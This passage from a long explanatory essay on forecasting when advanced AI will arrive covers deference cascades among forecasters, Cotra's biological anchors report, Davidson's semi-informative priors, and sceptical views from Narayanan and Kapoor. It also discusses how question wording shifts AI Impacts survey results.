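Yudkowsky does defer to some people. He once spent two months writing a script to teach groups about sunk costs, although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised him to find volunteers and improvise. She understood his reasons and still disagreed, but he trusted his own judgement over hers, and the script failed. He concluded that he was no better than Salamon at telling which of them was thinking more clearly, and he now hesitates to disagree with her once she has heard his reasons. He had the more impressive public record as a teacher at the time, so a rule of deferring to reputation would have wrongly favored him.

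Gregory Lewis, who argued for the opposite view in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, replied that Yudkowsky's position holds only if groups of experts are often bad at finding the truth and outsiders can reliably tell when they are. Lewis thought the record of Yudkowsky and his circle counted against the second condition. He credited them with one big success, on AI, and little else. Yudkowsky himself warns in *Living in an inadequate world* that sloppy thinkers will see broken institutions wherever they look, whether or not the institutions are broken.

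The one success was seeing early that AI would be important. That is easier than knowing the year AI will arrive, so the success matters less for judging timelines than someone who cares only about AI might think.

### Whether to defer to superforecasters

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued in 2026 that superforecasters' views on AI should barely change people's minds. He would defer to someone with a good record on the exact subject, or someone from a field that selects strongly for being right, such as mathematics. He would also defer to someone whose sound arguments keep changing his mind, or someone honest and much more intelligent than he is.

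Larsen thinks superforecasters meet none of these conditions on AI. They have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, and the ones he has met seemed sensible but knew little about the subject. Most of their arguments relied on base rates, such as how rarely new technologies threaten extinction. He thinks they picked the wrong base rate, because advanced AI is more like a new intelligent species than an ordinary technology.

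A critic replied that forecasting AI's effects requires predicting regulation and how quickly firms adopt the technology, as well as what AI can do. The critic argued that nobody has a proven record on all of these, so there are no clear experts, and Larsen should be less sure of his own view too. The critic also found it partly circular for Larsen to use his own opinions about AI to decide that other people argue badly about it. Larsen agreed that he was relying on his own opinions, but said that judging people's arguments is one proper way to decide whether to trust them.

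Larsen is right that a person can only judge arguments with her own judgement. But she will usually judge the arguments of people who disagree with her to be bad, so that is weak evidence that she is right. Deferring to superforecasters doesn't always mean expecting slower progress. In the 2026 LEAP survey, superforecasters expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours two years sooner than the experts did.

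### The biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, produced the best-known inside view of the early 2020s. In a 2020 report, she forecast when transformative AI would arrive, defining it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, at 20–30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. She took her reference points, or anchors, from biology. The highest was the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over all of evolution, about 10⁴¹ arithmetic operations. She combined the anchors into a probability distribution with a median of roughly 10³⁵ operations, about a trillion times what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

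She then estimated how quickly computing would get cheaper, how much more developers would spend, and how far better methods would reduce the amount of computing required. Her median estimate was about 2050. She expected the cost of computing to halve every two and a half years, which would make it about 4,000 times cheaper over 30 years. Larger budgets and better methods would have to cover the rest of the trillionfold gap.

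Yudkowsky rejected the whole framework in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that we can infer almost nothing about one from a figure for the other. A brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. In the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he summed up his reply to Cotra by saying that neither of them knew when AGI would arrive, that her premises were clearly false, and that if she insisted he name the direction of her error, her timelines were too long.

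Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, answered that he used the report to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. He thought it made it hard to be confident that transformative AI would not arrive this century, and that it left room for a much earlier date. Another participant in the 2025 discussion defended the method as the "worst form of timelines prediction except all the other approaches". Yudkowsky thinks saying "I don't know" is better than saying many wrong things. But a grantmaker who says "I don't know" still has to decide how much to spend this year, and that decision will rest on an implicit guess about dates.

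Daniel Kokotajlo accepted Cotra's framework and tried different settings in her spreadsheet to find the source of their disagreement. He wrote *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) about the setting that made the most difference. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. He asked readers to imagine that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016, and to estimate how likely it was that transformative AI would have appeared by the end of 2020. Cotra's distribution implied an answer of about 50%, while his own was 90%.

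He also worked out how changing this answer would change the date. Someone who answers 80% has to move 30 percentage points of Cotra's probability from above 10³⁵ operations to below it. If she spreads those points in proportion to the probability already there, 18 of them fall before the point, a little after 2040, where Cotra's cumulative probability reaches 30%. That raises the cumulative probability there to 48%, so the median moves about ten years earlier, to the early 2040s.

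Kokotajlo and Cotra published their reasoning as well as their medians, so other people could challenge it. One of Kokotajlo's five ideas for using the extra computing power was to simulate brain-like networks and improve them by trial and error. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked why nobody had managed this for a roundworm, which has only 302 neurons. By the same arithmetic, that search would cost about $3. Kokotajlo replied that worms might be harder to simulate per neuron than people, but he became less confident in the idea. After hearing from other sceptics, he lowered his overall answer from 90% to 80%.

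Cotra's own forecast has moved earlier, and in 2022 she put her median at about 2040. She has since said that she defers heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, because they understand the arguments and have more practical experience with the newest systems. She now works at METR. According to the introduction to her 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, she placed third out of 413 in a contest to forecast AI developments. She sees a meaningful chance that the next 23 years will bring as much change as the last 10,000. That isn't a median, so we can't use it to measure how far her forecast has moved from 2050.

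Opinions of the report still differ. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander praises it for predicting the AI boom and for seeing that more computation would bring better AI. Yudkowsky complains in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that bad timelines like the report's controlled how money was spent.

One person who replied to Yudkowsky doubted that Cotra's dates had aged worse than his. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that children conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which they would start in about 2028. None of these dates has arrived. Cotra's revision suggests that her first median was too late, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's dates are right.

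### How a deference cascade forms

Many people who quoted Cotra's date had not worked through her model. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that only a small fraction of people who stated a timeline had formed their own view. If so, people were treating each other's dates as independent evidence when most of those dates came from the same ten or so forecasters.

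Lewis gives an example of how this can happen. Adam thinks a claim is 80% likely and says so. Beatrice privately thinks 40%, but she respects Adam, so she averages their views and announces 60%. Charlie also privately thinks 40%. He averages his view with the two published figures and announces 60% as well. This is higher than the 53% average of their private views because Charlie has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times, once directly and half again through Beatrice's figure.

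If seven more people arrive who privately think 40% and follow Charlie's method, each will announce 60%. A newcomer then sees one person at 80% and nine at 60%. Although everyone was honest and trying to be modest, the published figures average 62%, while the ten private views average only 44%. The close agreement may also make the newcomer more confident than she should be.

Clarke worried that a community could come to think the question was nearly settled because its members kept hearing the same views. People who talk mostly to each other could also drift towards the same date for no good reason.

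In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke and McCaffary (2023) asked 91 users of two online forums whom they deferred to most. Respondents named themselves and Cotra most often, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano came next. Clarke and McCaffary grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because the three based their views on similar assumptions.

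Anyone could take part in the survey, so the sample may not be typical. Respondents may also have overstated their independence. One of them later suspected that what he called his inside view was mostly confusion and beliefs he had picked up from the people around him.

A standard formula shows how much shared opinions reduce the value of a crowd. Suppose n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average's error is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times that of a single forecaster. If the errors were independent, it would be 1/n. The group is therefore worth this many independent forecasters:

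n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten people with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent forecasters is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more people of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2. Halving the correlation to 0.25 raises the effective number for the original ten to about 3.1.

The correlation in the formula is between people's errors, not their forecasts. Ten people may give the same date because they have all read good evidence correctly. Nobody can measure the errors in AGI forecasts until AGI arrives, so the formula can't yet be used to calculate how many independent opinions there are about AI timelines.

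Cascades could shorten or lengthen timelines, and Kokotajlo thought they lengthened them in his own community. He said that people with timelines under 15 years often kept quiet, partly because they feared their arguments would help someone build dangerous AI, and partly because outsiders found short timelines stranger than long ones. The reaction of outsiders was probably a stronger reason then than it is now, when the heads of AI companies predict powerful AI within a few years.

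### Reporting two numbers

Lewis's remedy is to state the inside view and the all-things-considered view separately. Some people call these an impression and a belief, terms that go back at least to a 2008 blog discussion started by the programmer Hal Finney. Lewis thinks the inside view is usually more useful to publish, because other people can combine it with their own without counting anyone's opinion twice.

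Political pollsters face a similar problem, known as herding. If they adjust their results towards those of other pollsters, each poll looks more respectable, but the average of the polls becomes less accurate.

In his post about the trillionfold increase in computing, Kokotajlo gave an inside view of 99% that the extra computing would be enough. He lowered this to 90% out of humility, to account for unknown problems and in deference to others. That change raised the chance that the extra computing would not be enough from 1% to 10%.

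He also polled his readers on the question. He later recalled that their inside views implied notably shorter timelines than their all-things-considered views did, and offered this as weak evidence that deference lengthens timelines. The evidence is weak because the poll asked for a probability in an imaginary world rather than a date, and the respondents had just read his argument for a high probability. He later found several people who gave lower answers than the poll had suggested.

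The two numbers are hard to separate. Even the forecaster who tries to keep deference out of his published figures said, in his reply to Ord's Forethought essay, that deference was hard to remove completely because he had formed his view by talking to many different people.

A reader of Lewis's essay suggested that forecasters report three numbers: what the model implies, what they believe after allowing for the model's flaws, and what they believe after also hearing from their peers. Halstead's adjustments to the AI Futures model would go into the second number. Reporting all three is more precise, but few people will remember them, since many already quote a whole distribution as a single year.

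Clarke makes an easier request, that people say how they arrived at their dates. A person might say that she defers to Cotra, who seems to have thought about it most, or that she spent half an hour putting her own numbers into Cotra's framework and got a median of 2030, but hasn't checked its assumptions. A listener then knows roughly how much new evidence the date provides. Knowing this would have prevented most of the damage in the example of Adam and Beatrice.

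### If averages do better, why not defer?

The most obvious objection to relying on an inside view is that the average of many forecasts usually beats most of the individual forecasts. A reader of Yudkowsky's argument raised this objection and suggested that he enter a forecasting tournament. Another replied that this is compatible with relying on an inside view, because a careful average of the forecasts of people who think for themselves should also beat nearly all of them.

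Larsen answers that if everyone in a group keeps adjusting to everyone else, fewer people come up with new ideas. Beliefs also get vaguer as they spread, because the people who adopt them understand the reasons less well than the person who first had them. If everyone defers, no one produces new reasons, so the group's average view can only reflect what someone has already worked out.

A reader of *In defence of epistemic modesty* described an unpublished simulation of this problem. People guess the weight of a cow one after another. Each sees the cow imperfectly and announces a mixture of her own observation and the crowd's average so far:

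guess = D × (crowd average) + (1 − D) × (own observation)

Here D is the weight she gives to the crowd. The crowd's average still approaches the true weight as long as D is below 100%, but more slowly as D rises. Under this rule, if the first person reports only what she sees and everyone after her sets D at 50%, the average after 100 guesses is about as accurate as 42 independent observations. If they set D at 80%, it is only about as accurate as five.

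Each person still has a reason to defer. In the crowd that defers by half, someone who arrives after 100 guesses and copies the average will have a typical error less than a third as large as if she had followed the rule. But if everyone copied, the crowd would learn nothing beyond the first observation. The person who made the simulation compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by not contributing, but the group does worse when everyone does this.

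The reply defends inside views as contributions to a discussion, but grants that the average may well be the better forecast. Larsen says people should speak from their own views even if this makes what they say less accurate on average. So the argument gives someone choosing a career or writing a law no reason to act on her inside view alone. Lewis similarly thinks a researcher may work as if her unpopular view were right, since she might discover something, while still believing that the experts are probably correct. One of Larsen's critics would argue from the inside view but let the uncertainty of the outside view influence what he does.

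Yudkowsky wouldn't accept this compromise as a general rule, because he thinks a person's best estimate can properly differ from the consensus when she has good grounds to trust her own reasoning. This is a claim about accuracy, and he says he would start to take modesty very seriously if he saw its advocates outperforming him and others.

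## Starting from base rates and distrusting unsupported probabilities

Other people are wary of both expert opinion and forecasters' own models. They make two independent claims. The first is that forecasts should start from the historical record, and anyone who expects something faster has to show why. The second is that a probability is only a guess unless it is backed by data on similar events, a tested theory or a proven forecaster.

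### The case for a historical default

In almost any decade, somebody can give detailed reasons why a new technology will soon change everything. Most of these people turn out to be wrong or much too early, although their arguments sounded good at the time. A forecaster who says AI is different therefore needs a kind of evidence that the earlier forecasters didn't have.

AI has a long history of such forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, cites a study of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in.

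This record is less damning than it sounds. AGI has not arrived, so every prediction whose date has passed was too early, and the list of failures would look much the same whether AGI were one year away or a hundred.

There is also a political argument for putting the burden of proof on people who expect drastic change. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that a government restricting the open release of AI models owes people an explanation, unlike someone quoting odds on a horse race, because it makes them give up something valuable to prevent a speculative harm. They conclude that those who want restrictions must justify their estimates and answer the suspicion that these are too high. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, since nobody is using low estimates to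 limit people's freedom.

This is a sound rule for deciding who has to justify a law, but it doesn't help decide which estimate is more accurate, because a forecaster who can't justify a restriction to the public may still be right about the date.

### Choosing a reference class

A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. It might start with everyone in the same city and then narrow the group by age and type of car. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of data might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate.

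Political events are harder to classify. Before 2015, no country had left the eurozone, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Each of these classes has its own base rate, and a forecaster has to judge which one is most similar to the case in relevant respects.

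With AI, the choice of reference class can reverse the conclusion. Someone who groups AI with other general-purpose technologies will think of electricity. According to research that Sarma and colleagues cite, productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. Someone who looks at past predictions of AI will see that they were too early and expect the same of the latest ones.

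People with short timelines can also appeal to history. METR's 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If the default is that steady trends continue, whoever predicts that this one will stop has to explain why. A sceptic can answer that exponential trends always stop eventually, and that AI research has already been through several "winters" in which progress slowed. To get a base rate from this, she would need to count how many comparable trends broke within a few years, and the two sides would probably disagree about which trends are comparable. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, is the usual example of a trend that lasted, but it may have lasted partly because chip makers used it as a target.

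Some of these reference classes are also evidence about different questions. The history of electricity helps forecast when AI will change the economy, while METR's trend helps forecast what AI models will be able to do.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

A forecaster who can't settle on one reference class can use several. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did this for AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He defined AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learns each year how much effort has gone into the field and that AGI has not yet arrived. He asked how likely she should think AGI is in the years ahead.

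The classical answer is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a try with the same unknown chance of success. The rule starts by assuming that every possible chance is equally likely, and this gives 50% for the first year. Applied to AGI, it implies that researchers in 1956 had a 91% chance of succeeding within ten years. Even after 64 years of failure, it still gives 20% by 2036. Davidson rejected this because ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. He replaced the 50% with a lower first-year chance, f. After n failed years, in the version he preferred, the formula is:

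chance for the next year = 1 / (n + 1/f)

Each failure lowers the chance a little, because it is some evidence that the problem is hard. To get the chance over several years, we multiply the chances of failing in each year. Nearly all the terms cancel, which leaves:

chance within the next k years = k / (n + 1/f + k − 1)

Davidson's central value for f was 1/300. From 1956 to the end of 2020, 64 years passed without AGI, and the period from then to the end of 2036 adds 16 more. The chance of AGI in those 16 years is therefore 16/379, or 4.2%, which is the figure in his report.

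He took f from four reference classes. The table shows what each implies for 2036. The figures for 1/130 and 1/170 come from putting his values into the formula.

| Reference class | What Davidson took from it | First-year chance | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | 1/300 (1/3000 to 1/50) | 4.2% (0.5% to 12%) |
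| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten, with fewer than 0.5 expected to succeed in ten years | Below 1/100 | Below 8.9% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two in history | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year | 1/170 | 6.4% |

Davidson thought the conjectures had the best data but were the least like AGI. He found the scientific fields most relevant, but he had listed only successes, so he had to adjust for the projects that never worked. He called all four arguments fairly weak and said a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

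His preferred range for f was 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036. He then counted research effort instead of years. His central estimate was 8% when he measured effort by the work of AI researchers, and 15% when he measured it by the computation used to train the largest systems. These estimates are higher because both quantities were growing quickly, so a large share of all the tries would fall before 2036. His final estimate combined the three versions and gave a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible. It was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

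With f at 1/300, a person in 1956 would have given AGI a 5.1% chance of arriving in the next 16 years, and 64 years of failure lower the chance for the following 16 years only to 4.2%. This goes against the common sceptical argument that researchers have been promising AGI for sixty years and have never delivered. Someone who expected a very long wait from the start has little reason to lower her estimate after 64 years without AGI. Davidson concluded that a figure much below 5% has to come mainly from a belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

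### What the method leaves out

The person in isolation never learns what AI systems can do. Davidson listed this as a weakness, and in 2021 he thought it made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems of the time were far from AGI. Most forecasters would now say it makes them too low. The version that counts years gave AGI a 0.275% chance of arriving in 2021. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the chance for 2027 is 0.270%. It is lower because 2021 through 2026 count as six more failures, regardless of what AI learned to do in those years.

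Hardly anyone's forecast is still close to this base rate. The AI Futures forecasters give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI, a milestone much like Davidson's AGI, before 2028, which is more than a hundred times higher. Even the LEAP experts, whose timelines are long by current standards, gave answers that imply about a 20% chance of a somewhat easier milestone by 2039, compared with the formula's 3.4% for 2027 to 2039. The versions that count researchers or computation would come closer, but forecasters with short and long timelines both rely mostly on evidence that the method excludes.

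Not everyone accepts the method even as a starting point. A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method, objected that nobody can say what the "first trial" of AGI was, let alone give it a sensible probability that bears on all later trials. Davidson had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that his results depend on the inputs and not on whether research really consists of separate trials. When he modeled AGI as a series of steps to complete in order, the yearly chance of reaching it began much lower, but after a few decades it was within a factor of two of the original model's. This happens because a person who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow for the possibility that only one does.

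The method is still useful for working out how much evidence a forecaster needs. To move from 4.2% to 50%, she needs evidence that is about 23 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. Starting from Davidson's overall figure of 8%, she needs a factor of about 12. A single benchmark result would probably not be enough, but several independent pieces of evidence could be, if each were three times as likely if AGI is near. Five benchmarks that improve together may not be independent, and so may provide little more evidence than one.

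### When a probability has support

Narayanan and Kapoor object to a different step, turning evidence into a number. In their 2024 essay, they describe three ways a forecaster can persuade a sceptic. She can count similar events, as the insurer does. She can deduce the probability from a well-supported theory. For example, scientists have never observed an asteroid strike large enough to threaten humanity, but they have seen thousands of small ones and can model how the frequency of impacts falls with size. Or she can point to her record on similar questions.

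They argue that none of these works for the risk that AI will cause human extinction, because nothing like it has happened before and no theory of AI compares with the physics of asteroids. The estimates also vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert put the risk by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, with no quantitative models.

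A good track record isn't much reason to trust an unsupported probability either. If someone who was excellent at predicting elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe her. Scores also barely reflect mistakes about rare events. In the essay's example, one forecaster knows the true probability of everything, and another is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. We would have to score about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would have the better Brier score.

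Only part of this applies to timelines. The problem with rare events mostly disappears, because the two sides disagree about much larger probabilities. If one forecaster says 30% and another says 10% for each of a set of independent events that really happen 30% of the time, the first has a 95% chance of having the better score after about 60 events. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI milestones are more workable than forecasts of extinction, and that a person's success in predicting some milestones is evidence about their forecasts of other milestones.

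But AGI will arrive only once, so the 60 questions would have to be about nearer events, such as benchmark scores and company revenues. A person could be good at those and still be wrong about AGI. Sarma and colleagues make this point about the two groups people usually consult, AI researchers and superforecasters. The researchers know the subject but not how to forecast, the superforecasters have the opposite problem, and there is no evidence on how to weigh the two groups' forecasts about AGI.

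Questions about AGI also tend to be either vague or too easy. At the time of the essay, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but they thought that passing exams is weak evidence of whether AI can replace workers. They said that if they had thought the question was about real parity, they would have wanted governments to make a safe transition to AGI a global priority.

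Theory and similar events give timelines only a little support. Narayanan and Kapoor mention forecasts that compare an AI system's computation with the brain's, as Ajeya Cotra's did, and call their assumptions far shakier than those behind asteroid models. Davidson's reference classes give figures that differ by a factor of more than 20. By Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, a forecaster can earn trust in her probabilities for AI milestones in the next year or two, but a median of either 2028 or 2060 for AGI is poorly supported.

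They object to governments limiting people's freedom because of forecasts, not to forecasting as research or to companies and individuals using forecasts for their own decisions.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their long essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects will take decades, because firms and institutions have to change before they can make full use of a new technology. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal", so the word doesn't mean that the effects will be small.

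Narayanan, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the process into four stages. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters use the products, for example to make simple apps for themselves. Finally, people change how they live and work to suit the technology, perhaps until everyone has highly personalized software. He stresses the gap between models and products, because tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it will be useful. A forecaster who extrapolates test scores is measuring the first stage, but the historical delays come mostly in the later ones.

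Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered in a 2025 essay, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that people are already taking up AI much faster than the comparison with electricity suggests, including in serious professional work. *AI is not normal technology*, a later reply by another writer, makes many of the same points with a further year of evidence. Sarma and colleagues set out the wider argument that highly capable AI could speed up its own adoption. Electric motors couldn't redesign the factory around themselves, but an AI that learns on the job and adapts to an organisation might do the equivalent.

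The evidence on adoption so far fits both views. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but a study of Danish workers found almost no effect on the labor market up to early 2024. In a METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools from early 2025, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date. Electricity also had small economic effects in its early years and later transformed the economy, so small early effects from AI can't show that it won't do the same.

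The comparison with electricity seems strongest for forecasts about the whole economy, and is a much weaker objection to the AI Futures milestones. An Automated Coder only has to be useful to the AI company that built it, which employs the people who understand it best and has a strong incentive to use it immediately. That company doesn't have to wait for hospitals or insurers to change their procedures. If AI then accelerated AI research, capabilities could improve greatly inside the company while the rest of the economy changed slowly. To rule this out, Narayanan and Kapoor would need a separate argument that AI research also has slow stages, such as long experiments or a shortage of computing power.

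The two authors restated their position and compared it with *AI 2027* in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They think a middle ground between the two is hard to find, and that people committed to one worldview have trouble understanding the other. But two months later, they and their opponents jointly published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

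### Planning without a number

Sarma and colleagues assess the debate from outside both camps, although they thank Narayanan, Kokotajlo and Cotra for comments. They also disclose that language models drafted most of their text and that the human authors checked it. They rate several signals on consistency and independence rather than accuracy. They give their lowest rating to predictions of a specific AGI date, because nobody has a track record and small changes to a model's inputs move the date a long way. They give their highest rating to growth in computing power and investment, and also to the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates, because surveys, prediction markets and models all show it. That last rating may be too high, because people who answer surveys and bet in markets also read about the models.

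The review gives forecasts of AI's economic impact the same low rating as forecasts of specific dates. This counts equally against confident predictions that AI will transform the economy within a few years and confident predictions that it will take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their 2024 essay raised a similar difficulty, asking how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They might answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions, but that would justify only leaving AI unrestricted for now. To claim that restrictions would increase the risk, they need a forecast of their own.

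The essay and the RAND review recommend planning that doesn't depend on an exact probability. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk from AI is negligible. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that policymakers can ask experts to express their uncertainty in forms other than a probability.

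People who decline to state a probability still act as though they had one. Suppose a ministry could spend $10 million on a plan for mass unemployment that would save $200 million if AGI arrived within ten years and nothing otherwise. If the ministry cares about expected costs, rejecting the plan makes sense only if the chance of AGI by then is below 5%. A minister who rejects it because nobody can know the probability makes the same choice as one who is sure the probability is below 5%.

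But the implied forecast can be very loose. If the plan would save $2 billion, it is worth buying at any chance above 0.5%, so someone who thinks the chance is 5% and someone who thinks it is 60% can both support it. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice suits plans like this best. It is less useful for a plan that costs $60 million and would save $200 million, which is worth buying only if the chance is above 30%. The same two people would disagree about whether to buy that one, and the minister can't choose between them without taking a view on the probability.

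## How the wording of a question changes the forecast

A minister who needs a probability for AGI will probably take it from a survey of experts. In the largest surveys of AI researchers, a seemingly trivial change in the wording of the question moves the answer by decades, which is more than the gap between the forecasts of many people who argue about timelines in public.

### Every task or every occupation

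AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked when AI would outperform people at everything, and gave random groups different versions of the question.

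One group of 1,714 people gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group of 774 gave dates for "full automation of labor" (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, not what anyone would adopt, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

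In the combined forecasts, the chance that machines can do every task reached 50% in 2047, and the chance that they can do every occupation reached 50% in 2116. The second date should be no later than the first, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the FAOL group may have allowed for a war or some other disaster. The FAOL group also first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. The most popular choices were jobs in computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field. Picturing a hard case just before answering could have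 led them to give a later date. The word "occupation" may also have made people think of physical labor, or of companies actually replacing their staff, despite the instructions.

If the FAOL group allowed for disasters, 2116 may be the better forecast of what will happen. But if they were imagining how slowly companies replace staff, their answer is weak evidence of what AI will be able to do.

| Round | People analysed | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
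|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The figures for 2024 come from a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts collected the survey answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% replied. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey drew its names from.

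The gap between the dates for HLMI and full automation of labor seems to be closing only because both dates are getting nearer. Measured from the year of each survey, full automation was forecast to be 3.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024.

The trend is easier to trust than any single date, since AI Impacts has kept its questions almost the same. Other researchers ran a follow-up in 2019 but reworded many of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Even the trend needs some care, because its size depends on the question. Between 2022 and 2023 the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier, while the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved by an average of one year. Researchers expected most of those tasks within ten years, so the dates had less room to move.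 Still, researchers seem to change their forecasts much more easily when asked about AI doing everything than when asked about specific tasks.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the answer. Half of the respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each. The other half saw three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and estimated the probability of success within each. Someone with a settled view should give answers that lie on the same probability curve in both formats.

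In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw survey answers from 2023. The table shows the median answer to each question.

| Milestone | People who named the years | People who named the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

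HLMI reaches even odds after 20 years in one column and 40 in the other. The combined curves that Grace and colleagues fitted show the same doubling, from 17 years to 34. Citing the same survey, a journalist could truthfully write either that the typical AI researcher gives even odds that machines will beat us at every task within 20 years, or that the typical researcher sees only a 10% chance of machines being able to do every job within 50 years.

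The effect also appears in forecasts of narrower milestones, such as the automation of retail sales. People who answered with probabilities gave that milestone a median probability of 50% by 2043. Only about 15% of those who answered with years put their 50% point after 2043.

People who see "10, 20 and 40 years" may take those figures as a hint about the plausible range, though this is a guess. Nobody has shown which format gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues give the formats equal weight.

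These effects are large compared with the known differences between respondents. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Changing the form of the answer moved the date by 17 years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it by 69.

Many respondents probably had no date in mind before they took the survey. This supports the sceptics' complaint that such probabilities are guesses, at least when people have only a few minutes to think. The complaint applies less to Kokotajlo and Erdil, who have spent years working with their definitions, and rewording the question won't resolve their disagreement.

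The researchers also seemed to underestimate how much they disagreed. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much their view of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% said "a lot". But among those who gave the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years.

### Getting 2047 and a much later date from the same answers

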